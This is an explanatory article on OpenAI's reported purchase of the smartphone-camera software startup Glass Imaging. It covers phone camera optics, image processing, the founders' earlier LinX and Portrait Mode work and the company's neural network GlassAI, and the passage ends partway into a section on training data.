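# OpenAI's purchase of the camera startup Glass Imaging

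## What OpenAI bought, and how a phone camera makes a picture

Glass Imaging is a startup in Los Altos, California, that makes software for smartphone cameras. Two former Apple engineers founded it in 2019. On 14 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had bought it in a deal valuing it at more than $300 million. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither company had announced the purchase by the next day, when *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the story. The startup's product, GlassAI, is a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) that turns the raw signal from one particular camera into a finished picture and corrects faults in that camera's lens and sensor.

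How much such software can achieve depends on what a phone camera loses between the scene and the saved file, and on how much of that can be recovered. Much of this depends on the camera's size.

### Why phone cameras are small

A phone is 7 to 10 mm thick. The housing and the circuit board behind the sensor leave 5 or 6 mm for the optics, according to *Smartphone imaging technology and its applications* (Blahnik and Schindelbeck, 2021), a review by two engineers at the lens maker ZEISS. That depth also limits the size of the sensor, because a lens must be farther from the sensor to spread its image over a larger area. A typical wide-angle phone lens is about 0.83 times as long as the diagonal of the image it casts, so 5 mm of depth allows a sensor with a 6 mm diagonal. A protruding camera bump and a more complex lens with seven elements can increase that diagonal to about 12 mm. A full-frame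 camera, the larger kind that professionals carry, has a sensor that measures 36 by 24 mm, with a diagonal of 43 mm.

Shrinking a full-frame camera sevenfold while keeping the same number of pixels cuts its weight by a factor of 343. But each pixel then has a forty-ninth of its former area and collects about a fiftieth as many photons. To compensate, the camera must either expose for about 50 times as long, which blurs the picture if hands shake or people move, or amplify the weak signal along with its noise.

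Phone makers have compensated with computation. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a phone's small aperture gathers roughly a hundred times less light than that of a digital single-lens reflex camera (DSLR), a larger camera with interchangeable lenses, but that the phone has roughly a hundred times more computing power.

A phone's thinness also limits zoom. A lens that magnifies distant things needs a long focal length, which is roughly the distance over which it brings parallel light to a point. Many phones therefore use a periscope design, in which a prism or mirror turns the light sideways so it can travel along the body of the phone. A lens's F-number is its focal length divided by the diameter of its aperture, the opening that lets in light. A lens with a focal length of 4 mm and an opening 2 mm wide is an F/2 lens. For a given focal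 length, a lower F-number means a wider opening and more light.

### What the lens does to a point of light

Every lens spreads light from a single point, such as a distant street lamp, into a small blurred spot on the sensor. Engineers call the shape of that spot the point spread function, or PSF. A picture is the sum of these spots, one for each point in the scene.

Part of the blur is aberration, which comes from the shape of the lens. Rays that pass near its edge do not land exactly where the central rays do, and red light comes to a focus in a slightly different place from blue, which leaves coloured fringes. Better designs reduce aberration, usually with more lens elements and at higher cost. The rest is diffraction. Light is a wave, and a wave that passes through an opening spreads out behind it, more so when the opening is narrow. Even a flawless lens turns a point into a bright central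 spot with faint rings around it, and the spot has a known size:

spot diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × F-number

For example, the telephoto camera of the Honor Magic8 Pro, a recent Chinese phone, has an F/2.6 lens and a pixel pitch of 0.56 µm, according to *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Glass Imaging's own staff. Pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels, and a micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 µm, so the spot is 2.44 × 0.55 × 2.6, or about 3.5 µm across, which is roughly six pixels. Blahnik and Schindelbeck suggest that the spot should span about two pixels, which would require a lens of about F/0.8 for this sensor.

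The obvious remedy is a wider aperture, and manufacturers have been adopting it. The Oppo Find X9 Pro pairs 0.5 µm pixels with an F/2.1 lens, which shrinks the spot to 2.8 µm, still between five and six pixels wide. But Li and colleagues explain that a wider aperture also admits rays at steeper angles near the edge of the lens, and these rays contribute far more than their share of the aberration, which also blurs the image.

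Blahnik and Schindelbeck calculated how shrinking a camera affects contrast. They scaled an existing F/1.9 phone lens design and its pixels up and down together, and worked out how much contrast remained in a pattern of stripes that repeats every four pixels. The pattern kept 61 percent of its contrast at full-frame size and 50 percent at the design's real size, with pixels of 0.78 µm. It kept 19 percent at half the real size and none at a quarter. The blur from aberration shrinks with the lens, but the diameter of the diffraction spot stays at 2.44 wavelengths times the F-number. They concluded in 2021 that pixels far below 0.7 µm made little sense without lenses of about F/1.

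Manufacturers went well below that anyway. The two papers also differ over what limits telephoto cameras. The ZEISS engineers described lenses of around F/3.4 in which diffraction was the main limit, while Glass Imaging's staff blamed aberration. Apertures widened considerably between the two papers, so both may be right about the lenses of their time. The difference matters for software because no processing can recover detail beyond the diffraction limit from the measurements in a single exposure alone.

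That limit shows up when engineers measure sharpness. They photograph increasingly fine stripes and plot how much of the original contrast survives, a curve called the modulation transfer function (MTF). MTF50 is the stripe frequency at which contrast has fallen to half. It is measured in cycles per millimetre on the sensor, where one cycle is a dark stripe plus a light one. For a flawless lens, the curve reaches zero at 1 ÷ (wavelength × F-number). For the Honor telephoto, at F/2.6 in green light, that is about 700 cycles per millimetre, and contrast has already halved at about 280. Its pixels, 0.56 µm apart, could in principle register up to about 890 cycles per millimetre, but in green light any stripes finer than 700 reach the sensor as an even grey.

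Engineers often measure MTF50 on the processed picture, and processing can raise contrast, so a finished photograph may well score higher than a flawless lens does on its own. The score then reflects contrast that software has restored, and it does not by itself show whether the software restored it correctly.

### From colour filter to RAW data

The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of photodiodes that convert light into electric charge. A tiny lens over each pixel gathers the light and sends it through a colour filter, which is needed because a photodiode measures only the amount of light, not its colour. In the usual layout, which Bryce Bayer devised at Kodak in the 1970s, every square of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. Many 200-megapixel sensors use a coarser version, the Hex Bayer pattern, in which each colour covers a block of 4 by 4 pixels.

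A good phone sensor converts more than 70 percent of the photons that reach it into electrons, about twice the share that sensors converted ten or fifteen years before the Blahnik and Schindelbeck review. Each pixel fills up at 4,000 to 5,000 electrons, and anything brighter comes out as plain white. The pixels of a good single-lens reflex camera hold more than ten times as many electrons. Circuits on the chip then turn each pixel's charge into a number, typically on a scale of 1,024 steps in a phone. The RAW data is the grid of these numbers, each recording the brightness at one pixel through a filter of one colour.

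A pixel's reading fluctuates even when the scene does not change, because photons arrive at random. This fluctuation, called shot noise, is about the square root of the average number of electrons the pixel collects. A pixel that averages 4,000 electrons varies by about 63, or 1.6 percent, while one in shadow that averages 100 varies by about 10, or 10 percent. Better electronics cannot remove shot noise, and the only real way to make it a smaller share of the signal is to collect more light.

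Binning gets more light per value by adding up neighbouring pixels of the same colour so that they act as one larger pixel. On a Hex Bayer sensor, the camera can combine all 16 pixels of a block, which turns 200 megapixels into 12.5 and a pitch of 0.56 µm into 2.24 µm. Each combined pixel has 16 times the light and, relative to its signal, a quarter of the shot noise, but any detail within the block is lost. A sensor with large pixels would work as well in the dark, but small pixels let the camera bin at night and read every pixel in sunshine, or give neighbouring pixels different exposures to cover a wider range of brightness. In 2021, most phones with such sensors still saved pictures of about 12 megapixels.

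### Why blur is hard to undo

All of this fits into one line:

RAW = S(h ∗ x) + n

Here x is the scene as a perfect camera would render it and h is the PSF. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of the scene with a copy of the blurred spot and adds up the copies. S is the sampling, in which each pixel records one value through one colour filter, and n is the noise. Li and colleagues simulate RAW images in this order, applying the blur first, then the colour mosaic, then the noise. The formula is slightly simplified, because in a real lens the PSF changes from the centre of the picture to the corners and from one colour to another, and the amount of noise depends on the brightness.

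To recover x, software has to reverse the process, and the obvious method is deconvolution. A lens weakens stripes of each fineness by a known factor, so the software multiplies them by the inverse of that factor. At 600 cycles per millimetre, a flawless F/2.6 lens passes about 6 percent of the contrast in green light, so the software has to multiply by 16 to restore it. But the noise entered after the blur, so the lens never weakened it, and the software multiplies it by 16 as well. Noise at 2 percent of the original contrast rises to 32 percent. The noise is amplified more as the detail gets closer to the limit of 700 cycles, and past that limit the image contains only noise.

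That calculation assumes the PSF is known. If nobody has measured it, the problem has no unique answer even without noise, because infinitely many pairs of scene and blur produce the same picture, as Delbracio and colleagues point out. For example, the camera could have been perfect and the scene itself soft. Measuring the PSF of a particular camera module (one lens paired with one sensor) removes this ambiguity, which is a sound reason to tailor software to the module. It doesn't solve the problems of noise or the cut-off.

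To get further, software needs assumptions about what scenes look like, such as that most edges are clean and that the strokes of printed letters have an even width. Researchers call such an assumption a prior, and a neural network learns a very detailed one from its training pictures. This often lets the network tell faint detail from noise where a fixed formula fails. The same prior can also lead it to draw plausible eyelashes or brickwork that the sensor did not record. Such invented detail is often called hallucination, and there is no clear mathematical boundary between inventing detail and recovering it from a weak signal using good assumptions.

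### The conventional processing chain

Ordinary phones use an image signal processor (ISP), a chain of steps in hardware or software that turns RAW data into a viewable picture. The chain can have more than a dozen steps, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), and a dedicated chip completes it in milliseconds. Manufacturers arrange the steps differently and keep many details secret. Most ISPs first subtract the small value that a pixel records in total darkness, fill in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brighten the corners, where less light arrives.

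Demosaicing works out the full colour of every pixel. A pixel behind a red filter has no green or blue value, so the software estimates both from nearby pixels, giving more weight to similar ones to avoid smearing colours across edges. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimated this way. The estimates are good in smooth areas but can go wrong in fine texture, causing softness, false colour or moiré, the coarse bands that appear when a camera photographs a finely checked shirt. Larger cameras often have an extra filter that prevents moiré by blurring the image slightly. Phones have no room for this filter, which is 2 or 3 mm thick, and according to Blahnik and Schindelbeck they hardly need it, because the lens already blurs each point over more than one pixel. Demosaicing is harder on a Hex Bayer sensor at full resolution, because the gaps between blocks of red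 are four pixels wide instead of one.

Noise reduction averages each pixel with others that ought to have the same value, and the whole difficulty is in choosing them. The bilateral filter, a standard method, gives a neighbour the weight

exp(−d² ÷ a²) × exp(−Δ² ÷ b²)

where d is its distance, Δ is the difference in brightness, and a and b are settings. Close and similar pixels count for a lot, and pixels on the far side of a strong edge for almost nothing. The trouble comes with texture so faint that its differences in brightness are no larger than the noise. The filter has no means of separating the two and averages both away. Skin photographed in dim light turns waxy for this reason. The loss is permanent: in Blahnik and Schindelbeck's words such corrections "irrevocably smooth out small image details", and no later step can bring the details back.

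Merging frames reduces noise by collecting more light. The phone takes several RAW frames in quick succession, aligns them and combines them. If nothing moves, averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of frames, so eight frames leave about a third of it. In HDR+, the system Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, the merge comes before demosaicing and uses 2 to 8 frames, which the camera underexposes to protect bright areas. The software compares the frames tile by tile and blends them where they differ by no more than the expected noise. Where they differ by much more, probably because something moved, it uses only a single reference frame. A running child therefore comes out noisier than the wall behind, and if the software misses an alignment error, the child gets a ghostly double edge.

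A burst can also add detail. The user's hand trembles, so each frame samples the scene at slightly shifted positions, and a point captured through a red filter in one frame may be captured through a green one in the next. Google's Super Res Zoom uses these shifts to fill in colour from real measurements, without a separate demosaicing step. It needs to align the frames to within half a pixel, which becomes very hard in the dark or at magnifications beyond about two. Plain averaging reduces noise but does not sharpen the picture or remove lens blur.

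Most designs adjust colour and tone next. White balance divides the red, green and blue values by the estimated colour of the light, so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow lamp. A further conversion translates the sensor's own colours into standard ones. Tone mapping then reduces the 1,024 or more brightness levels of the RAW data to the 256 that an ordinary picture file holds for each colour. These steps create much of a brand's look. Manufacturers employ specialists called "golden eyes" to tune them, and some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in one region than in another. Rounding merges neighbouring brightness levels, and blown-out highlights stay blown out, but these steps do little harm to fine detail. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) treats tone mapping and colour correction as reversible in its test pipeline and attributes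 most of the distortion there to noise reduction and demosaicing. Compressing the picture into a JPEG file at the end causes further loss.

Sharpening is the step that comes closest to dealing with lens blur. The usual method is unsharp masking. The software blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds some of that detail back:

sharpened = u + κ(u − Gu)

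where u is the picture, G the extra blur and κ the strength. Li and colleagues state that this enhances apparent sharpness and recovers no high-frequency content. That is a bit too strong as mathematics, since the formula does amplify fine detail, by a factor of up to 1 + κ. In practice they are mostly right. Bringing stripes at 6 percent of their contrast back to full strength would take a κ of about 15, and that would cover the picture in grain and put bright halos around every edge. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on finding objects in RAW images, likewise lists overshoot at edges as the thing to avoid at this step. Phones therefore sharpen gently, and mostly the coarser detail that viewers notice, while noise reduction works against them on the finest.

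Of these standard steps, only the correction for dark corners uses a measurement of the lens that took the picture. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of lens measurements to the limited computing power of older phones and present it as the main weakness of the conventional ISP. They have a rival product to sell, and they somewhat overstate the problem. Polyblur, a method that Delbracio and others published in 2020, estimates a mild blur from the photograph itself and approximately reverses it with little computation. However, it has to infer the blur from a picture that earlier steps have already altered.

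Keeping the steps separate also lets engineers adjust them one at a time. If test users complain that faces look waxy, an engineer can find the noise filter and turn it down. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes the traditional chain as tunable and transparent, though it takes a lot of engineering.

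## The founders' earlier cameras: LinX, Portrait Mode and a cinema-style lens, 2011 to 2022

Glass Imaging's founders are Ziv Attar, its chief executive, and Tom Bishop, its chief technology officer. Before they sold software for other companies' cameras, they spent about a decade developing unusual cameras of their own to try to get around the size limits of a phone.

### LinX and its arrays of small cameras

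Attar had been a senior optics specialist at the Israeli defence company Rafael. He founded LinX Imaging in Israel with Andrey Tovchigrechko, a former algorithm developer at Samsung, according to domain-b's *Apple acquires Israeli DSLR-quality camera technology company LinX* (2015). domain-b gives the founding year as 2011, but LinX gave it as 2009 in a presentation that appeared in Image Sensors World's *LinX Imaging's Multi-Aperture Camera Offers Refocusing, Shallow DoF, HDR, 3D Depth Map* (2012). LinX was small and had raised several million dollars, and Attar's father was a shareholder.

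LinX replaced the single camera on the back of a phone with an array of two to four smaller ones. This makes the camera thinner because the height of a lens grows with the diagonal of its sensor. Replacing one sensor with two of half the area shortens the diagonal by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), and replacing it with four of a quarter the area shortens it by a factor of 2. In its 2014 press release, LinX claimed to have reduced camera height by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which matches this geometry.

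In an array, one sensor can also go without colour filters, which block much of the light. LinX said this tripled sensitivity. MacRumors' *A Look at LinX Camera Technology* (2015) describes three layouts. A pair with one colour and one monochrome sensor took better pictures in dim light and could make a rough map of distances. A square of four cameras made a much better map and captured a wider range of brightness. In the third layout, two small cameras measured distance so that a larger one beside them could focus quickly, even in near darkness.

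LinX's sample photographs looked brighter and less noisy than an iPhone 5s's, but LinX had an unfair advantage because its camera had more sensor area. Both cameras had eight megapixels in total, but LinX's array used two 4-megapixel sensors with 2.0 µm pixels and the iPhone used one sensor with 1.5 µm pixels, which gave LinX 32 square millimetres of sensor against 18. Each LinX sensor was nearly as large as Apple's, so this array can hardly have been much thinner. LinX also had a slim design, with two 5-megapixel sensors and 1.12 µm pixels, but MacRumors judged its picture quality to be about the same as the iPhone's. On these figures, LinX could make a camera thinner or improve its pictures, but it hadn't clearly done both.

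Phone makers were interested but did not commit. In 2012 LinX expected its first products to reach the market the following year, but in 2014 it still described the technology as ready for integration. It ran a successful pilot project with Samsung and held advanced talks about selling the company to Samsung or LG, according to Globes' *Apple acquires Israeli co LinX Imaging for $20m* (2015). Apple bought LinX in April 2015. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $20 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Israeli Camera Tech Company LinX Imaging for ~$20 Million* (2015), and Apple confirmed the purchase but did not say why it made it.

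### Bishop's research

Bishop came from academic work on restoring images. His university web page from the time, *Tom Bishop*, lists engineering degrees from Cambridge and a 2008 doctorate from the University of Edinburgh. His doctorate was on blind deconvolution, which removes blur without first measuring it. Glass Imaging later measured each camera in a laboratory, so it did not need the blind approach.

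At Heriot-Watt University, also in Edinburgh, Bishop worked on light field cameras. These cameras have a grid of tiny lenses in front of the sensor, each spreading incoming light over a group of pixels according to the light's direction, so one exposure contains many slightly different views of the scene. Software can use these views to refocus the picture afterwards or estimate distances, but each view is coarse because it has only one pixel per tiny lens. In *Light Field Superresolution*, Bishop, Zanetti and Favaro recovered a sharper picture by modelling how the optics form the image and adding assumptions about surfaces and textures. In *Full-resolution depth map estimation from an aliased plenoptic light field*, Bishop and Favaro showed that a single exposure could also yield a map of distances as fine as the recorded data.

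Both papers start from a precise model of the optics and work back to the scene, which is also the idea behind GlassAI. By 2012 Bishop was at Anthropics Technology in London, which is unrelated to the AI developer Anthropic. According to CXOTalk's *Ex-Apple Engineers*, an interview with both founders, he was at Apple from 2013 to 2018, so he arrived two years before Attar.

### How Portrait Mode works

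Apple introduced Portrait Mode with the iPhone 7 Plus in 2016. It keeps a person sharp and blurs the background, as a large camera does. In a large camera the blur comes from the lens. When a lens focuses on a nearby subject, the light from a very distant point spreads over a small disc on the sensor:

blur diameter ≈ focal length × aperture diameter ÷ subject distance

A phone lens with a focal length of 4 mm and an opening of 2 mm, focused at 1 m, produces a blur disc 8 µm across. A full-frame camera seven times as large, with a 28 mm lens and a 14 mm opening, produces a disc 392 µm across at the same focus distance. That disc is 49 times as wide, but the picture is only seven times as wide, so the blur looks seven times as strong.

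A phone has to calculate this blur using the distance to each part of the scene, which it measures with two cameras side by side.

The two cameras take a picture at the same moment. Software corrects for differences in magnification and alignment so that any point in the scene falls on the same row of pixels in both pictures. It then takes a small patch of one picture and searches the same row of the other for the patch that looks most similar. The sideways shift between the two patches is the disparity. Near objects shift much more than far ones, just as a finger close to the face jumps sideways when a person looks with one eye and then the other, while the wall behind it barely moves.

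Similar triangles convert the shift into a distance. A point straight ahead of the left lens is off to one side of the right lens, by the gap between the two lenses, called the baseline. Its image on the right sensor is off-centre in proportion:

disparity = focal length × baseline ÷ distance

For example, with a focal length of 4 mm, a baseline of 10 mm and a subject 1 m away, the disparity is 0.04 mm, or 40 pixels if each pixel is 1 µm wide. At 2 m it is 20 pixels. The software measures the disparity across the picture and uses the formula to calculate the distances. The result is a depth map, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

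This is the blur formula with the baseline in place of the aperture. Two small lenses 10 mm apart therefore give about as much depth information as one lens with a 10 mm opening, though they gather far less light.

The method gets less accurate with distance. In the same example, an error of one pixel at 1 m changes the estimated distance by less than 3 cm. At 5 m the disparity is only 8 pixels, and measuring 7 by mistake gives an estimate of 5.7 m. A reader of Image Sensors World asked LinX in 2012 whether such a short baseline didn't limit the range. LinX said it measured disparity in fractions of a pixel, which partly solves the problem. An error of a tenth of a pixel at 5 m changes the estimate by only about 6 cm. Portraits also need less accuracy, because the face is close and the background distance only has to be roughly right. Attar told CXOTalk that the depth map was not perfectly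 accurate but good enough to imitate the blur of a big camera.

In the last step, the software keeps everything at about the same distance as the face sharp and blurs the rest by spreading each pixel over a disc. The more a pixel's disparity differs from the face's, the larger its disc, which is also how blur grows in a real lens.

This goes wrong with hair. A strand 0.08 mm thick at a distance of 1 m covers about a third of a 1 µm pixel, so every pixel along it mixes hair with background and has no single correct distance. The matching makes this worse because the software gives each patch of pixels one distance. A patch nine pixels wide covers about 2 mm of the scene at 1 m, enough for several strands and the gaps between them.

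The head also hides part of the background from one camera but not the other. With a face at 1 m and a wall at 4 m, the disparities are 40 and 10 pixels, so a strip of wall about 30 pixels wide has no match. The software has to guess the distance there, right beside the hair. If it assigns a strand of hair to the wall, it blurs the strand along with the background, and if it assigns a piece of wall to the head, it leaves a sharp fringe of background around the hair.

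LinX claimed in a 2014 press release that its cameras were free of such artefacts and that its engineers had "solved all problems" in combining pictures from different positions, including hidden background. Bishop told Computer Vision News (2022) that software blur still produced faults around hair against a complicated background, including in Cinematic mode, Apple's version of the effect for video. Apple had owned LinX's technology for seven years by then, so LinX's claim was probably too optimistic.

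### Who gets the credit

In a funding announcement, Glass Imaging (2025) described its founders as the engineers who "led the team and created the technology behind the iPhone's Portrait Mode", and similar wording has spread from there. *Glass Imaging Secures US$20 Million*, in Optics and Photonics News, states that the two "co-led" the team. The biographies accompanying the CXOTalk interview instead credit Attar with leading several projects, including Portrait Mode, and Bishop with developing core technology for it. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*, wrote only that they worked on the computational photography behind Portrait Mode.

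The claim that the founders led the work on Portrait Mode rests mostly on their own word and that of their backers, though they plausibly played a large part. LinX specialised in measuring depth with several cameras, and Apple launched Portrait Mode, which was based on that technique, about a year and a half after buying the company. Bishop's account to Computer Vision News is also plausible. He said that Apple was "very resistant" to adding cameras and that it was hard to get the second one approved.

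The underlying idea predated both founders' careers at Apple. Another reader of Image Sensors World pointed out in 2012 that Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University had proposed stereo vision with several baselines about twenty years earlier. In November 2017 a different Israeli startup, Corephotonics, sued Apple for allegedly copying its patented smartphone camera technology, according to Fortune's *An Israeli Start-Up Is Accusing Apple of Stealing Its Smartphone Camera Technology* (2017).

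### A cinema lens for a phone

Attar and Bishop founded Glass Imaging in 2019. Phone cameras had improved through larger hardware and the merging of several frames, but the founders thought that progress was levelling off. Attar doubted that more processing was the remedy. Aldred's *Glass wants to make all smartphone lenses anamorphic* quotes an interview in which Attar said that noise reduction was reaching its limits and "pretty soon it will be pure hallucination". The company's first product was therefore a new kind of lens and sensor.

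The idea came from widescreen cinema. An anamorphic lens has different focal lengths horizontally and vertically, so it can squeeze a wide view sideways onto ordinary film. A second lens on the projector stretches the picture back to its proper width.

Glass Imaging wanted to use the same trick to fit a large sensor into a phone. Its proposed sensor measured 24 by 8 mm, against about 7 by 5 mm in an iPhone, according to PetaPixel's *Startup Uses Anamorphic Lenses to Improve Smartphone Image Quality* (2022). Behind an ordinary lens, a sensor of that shape would record a strip three times as wide as it is high. To fit a normal photograph onto it, the lens needs twice the focal length along the sensor's long side as along its short side. The image of a round plate on the sensor is then an oval twice as wide as it is high. Software makes the plate round again by stretching the short side of the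 image from 8 to 16 mm.

The stretching adds no detail. If the pixels are square, the camera samples the scene half as finely along the short side as along the long one, and the software has to interpolate the missing pixels.

In a periscope camera, a round lens can be no wider than the phone's thickness allows. An oblong lens is limited by that thickness in only one direction, so it can be wider in the other and have a larger opening. Renders in Computer Vision News show such a folded module, with a mirror, anamorphic lens elements and a large entrance window. But the sensor's 8 mm height is more than the 5 or 6 mm that the ZEISS engineers allowed for optics, so an upright sensor would need a thicker phone or a bump, unless a second mirror let it lie flat.

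The company's figures for the improvement varied. PetaPixel reported 11 times the imaging area of an iPhone, Bishop spoke of ten times more light, and Attar said around nine times in *Glass Imaging To Enable Smartphone Cameras To Replace Professional DSLR Cameras*, by LDV Capital, which led the company's first funding round. The figure of 11 is based on the area of the stretched picture, 24 by 16 mm. The sensor itself measures 192 square millimetres against the iPhone's 35, so it would collect 5.5 times the light at the same F-number. Nine times is possible only if the lens is also faster, for example F/1.5 against the iPhone's F/1.9. That much light would cut shot noise to a third relative to the signal.

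A wider opening also blurs the background optically, according to the first formula above, without needing a depth map or making errors around hair. Bishop presented this as the solution to Portrait Mode's faults, for both photographs and video. Each out-of-focus point takes the shape of the lens opening, so an oblong opening turns distant lights into ovals. Film-makers like these ovals, but Aldred, a photographer, found them "pretty freaky and unnatural" in a still from the prototype, especially because they lay at right angles to the ones familiar from cinema.

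The design had other drawbacks. It had no optical zoom, although the company argued that cropping images from its large sensor would still beat the zoom lenses on most phones. Autofocus worked very differently. The lens also introduced a lot of distortion and aberration, which the company planned to remove with software. Attar said they had designed the lens to keep these faults within limits they knew they could correct.

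The prototypes worked. LDV Capital's article gives a first-hand account of a module the size of a little finger, wired to an iPad, photographing a car's licence plate a block and a half away, and describes the result as better than that of a large Nikon on a tripod. But LDV had already invested in Glass Imaging, and the published comparisons with an iPhone 13 Pro Max came from the company.

In 2022 the company had about six people and hoped to license the design and reach the market within a couple of years, starting with expensive phones. No phone with the anamorphic lens appears to have gone on sale by September 2026. The Honor 600, which uses Glass Imaging's software, has an ordinary 200-megapixel main camera and zooms by cropping the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Years in the Making, Glass Imaging Is Delivering on its Promise* (2026). A phone maker can adopt software much more easily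 than a new lens, sensor and autofocus system, which probably explains why the software arrived first.

### Designing the lens and the network together

In June 2025 the company was still offering a combined package of optics and software for new devices. Optics and Photonics News described it as having a sensor twice the size of those in current phones and a lens opening up to ten times larger. The sensor figure is well below the five or six times of 2022. The difference may be partly due to which phones were used for comparison, since phone sensors vary so much in size. The original 24 by 8 mm sensor is less than three times as large as a phone sensor with a 12 mm diagonal, which is near the top of the range.

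Attar told CXOTalk that the company's longer-term goal was to change camera hardware. If software can correct a lens, the manufacturer can accept a worse one to get, for example, a lower price, a thinner phone or room for a larger sensor. Folding phones are an obvious candidate, because each side has only a half or a third of the usual depth for a camera.

But some faults are much easier to correct than others. Suppose one lens passes 80 percent of the contrast in most patterns of stripes but none at one particular fineness, while another passes 30 percent at every fineness. The first may look sharper in the RAW picture, but software can't recover the detail it lost. Software can restore the second lens's contrast by multiplying it by a little over three, though this makes the picture somewhat noisier. An engineer who designs the lens without considering the software, aiming for the sharpest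 RAW picture, might choose the wrong one.

Joint design, which the company calls deep optics, judges the lens by the finished photograph. Aggarwal, in *Computational Imaging*, a set of slides by one of the company's optics engineers, sets out the procedure. A computer starts with a scene that it knows exactly and simulates what the lens and sensor would record, including aberration and noise. A neural network turns that simulated RAW image into a picture. In the notation of the previous section:

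error = difference between N(S(h ∗ x) + n) and x

where N is the network and x is the true scene. The blur h depends on the lens parameters, such as the curvature and spacing of its elements. For each number in the network, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then nudges the number in the direction that lowers it. This is how engineers train any neural network. In joint design, the computer does the same with the lens parameters. After many rounds the lens and network have adapted to each other, and the lens may end up with blur that a conventional designer would reject but that this network can undo.

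The simulation has to be fast because the computer must recalculate the blur for different colours and parts of the picture every time the lens changes. Glass Imaging wrote its own program that uses graphics processors to trace light rays through a lens. Aggarwal reports that its results match those of Zemax, a standard commercial program for lens design, and that it runs about 100 times faster. A design that needs 100,000 rounds would take about 28 hours at one second per round, and nearly four months at 100 seconds.

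The company used the tool to design an anamorphic telephoto lens for phones with an aperture of F/1. Compared with the F/2.6 telephoto of the Honor Magic8 Pro, an F/1 lens would put almost seven times as much light on each square millimetre of sensor. It would also shrink the diffraction spot from 3.5 to 1.3 µm in green light, so much finer detail would reach the sensor. The ZEISS engineers thought very small pixels needed about this aperture. An aperture this wide also causes a lot of aberration, which makes the lens a natural test for joint design. Aggarwal gives only one F-number, although an anamorphic lens can have a different one in each direction.

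Aggarwal's slides compare a network trained for a fixed lens with a lens and network optimised together, and present the joint version as recovering more detail. These are the company's own examples, and a simulated lens is easier to match than a manufactured one. Mass-produced lenses vary slightly, so a network that depends on an exact blur could lose some of its advantage in real phones.

The slides also show a physical prototype of an anamorphic lens. When news of OpenAI's purchase broke in September 2026, Glass Imaging was still offering designs that combined optics and AI for devices with tight limits on size, weight and power, according to 林承志's (2026) Taiwanese report, *OpenAI傳收購Glass Imaging，是在替AI裝置準備眼睛？*.

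## GlassAI: one neural network in place of the processing chain

In November 2023 Glass Imaging introduced GlassAI, which works with the lenses and sensors already in phones. It turns a burst of RAW frames into a finished picture, as Attar explained in PetaPixel's *New Neural Network Could Majorly Improve Smartphone Photography* (2023). One network handles demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening and lens blur correction together, and the company trains a separate network for each camera module.

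### Measuring the camera

To measure a camera's blur, an engineer photographs something whose exact appearance is already known. Attar told CXOTalk that the usual method is to photograph a chart of black squares on white and look at their edges in the RAW data. The printed edges are almost perfectly sharp, so any gradual transition comes from the camera. If the readings across an edge are 0, 10, 40, 80 and 100, the differences between neighbours are 10, 30, 40 and 20, and these give the profile of the PSF in that direction. Edges at other angles give its profile in other directions. Coloured fringes along an edge show how far apart the different colours land.

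Glass Imaging keeps its procedure secret, but other researchers have published theirs. In *A Physics-Informed Blur Learning Framework for Imaging Systems* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues filled the frame with a checkerboard, took several RAW pictures at the lowest gain and averaged them to reduce noise. They measured how much contrast remained in each direction at increasing distances from the centre of the picture. A small neural network then estimated the shape of the light wave leaving the lens, and a standard optical formula converted that shape into a PSF. The program compared the contrast this PSF would produce with the measured contrast and adjusted the estimate. It worked outwards from the centre, where aberration is simplest, and used a second network to find the shifts between colours.

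The method assumes that the lens is symmetrical around its axis, so the same PSF, suitably rotated, applies at every point the same distance from the centre. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary round lens but would fail for Glass Imaging's anamorphic lens. It would probably also fail for many periscope cameras, which, according to Li and colleagues, characteristically have unequal horizontal and vertical blur.

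The PSF also changes with the conditions. *Correcting Optical Aberration via Depth-Aware Point Spread Functions* (Luo, Nie and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for every combination of colour, horizontal position, vertical position and distance to the subject. Attar's list also includes small autofocus errors and lens movement during image stabilisation. He guessed that one person would need a year to measure a single camera by hand. The company's partly robotic lab collects terabytes of data in a few hours to two days.

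Noise needs measuring too. A common method is to photograph an evenly lit surface many times and record how much each pixel's reading varies. Shot noise grows with the square root of the light, so the variance (the average squared deviation) rises in a straight line:

variance = a × brightness + b

Here a depends on the camera's gain setting, and b is the noise the electronics add even in darkness. The sensor's design determines the colour filter layout. Aggarwal lists Bayer, quad and hex patterns, and layouts with white pixels, among those GlassAI supports.

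The company's figures for the total time have grown. In 2023 Attar said that training took "a few days". He told CXOTalk that measuring and training together could start on a Monday and finish by Thursday, with 20 or 30 minutes of human work. Aggarwal's later slides give one to two weeks per camera, which may include adapting the network to the phone's chip and checking the results. Attar said that at phone makers, by contrast, hundreds or thousands of people spend up to six months tuning a new camera. This comparison somewhat overstates GlassAI's advantage, because those people also tune colour and tone, which GlassAI normally leaves to the manufacturer.

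Mass-produced lenses vary, which matters here too because one measurement has to serve every phone with the same module. Chen and colleagues point out that assembly and ageing also change the blur. Li and colleagues leave the variation between devices to future work. The company could train the network on a range of slightly different PSFs, which would make it more tolerant of this variation but probably less precise for any one phone.

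### Making pairs of pictures

The network learns from pairs of images of the same scene, one a RAW image as this camera would record it and the other a clean picture. The clean picture is the hard one to get, because the phone can't take it.

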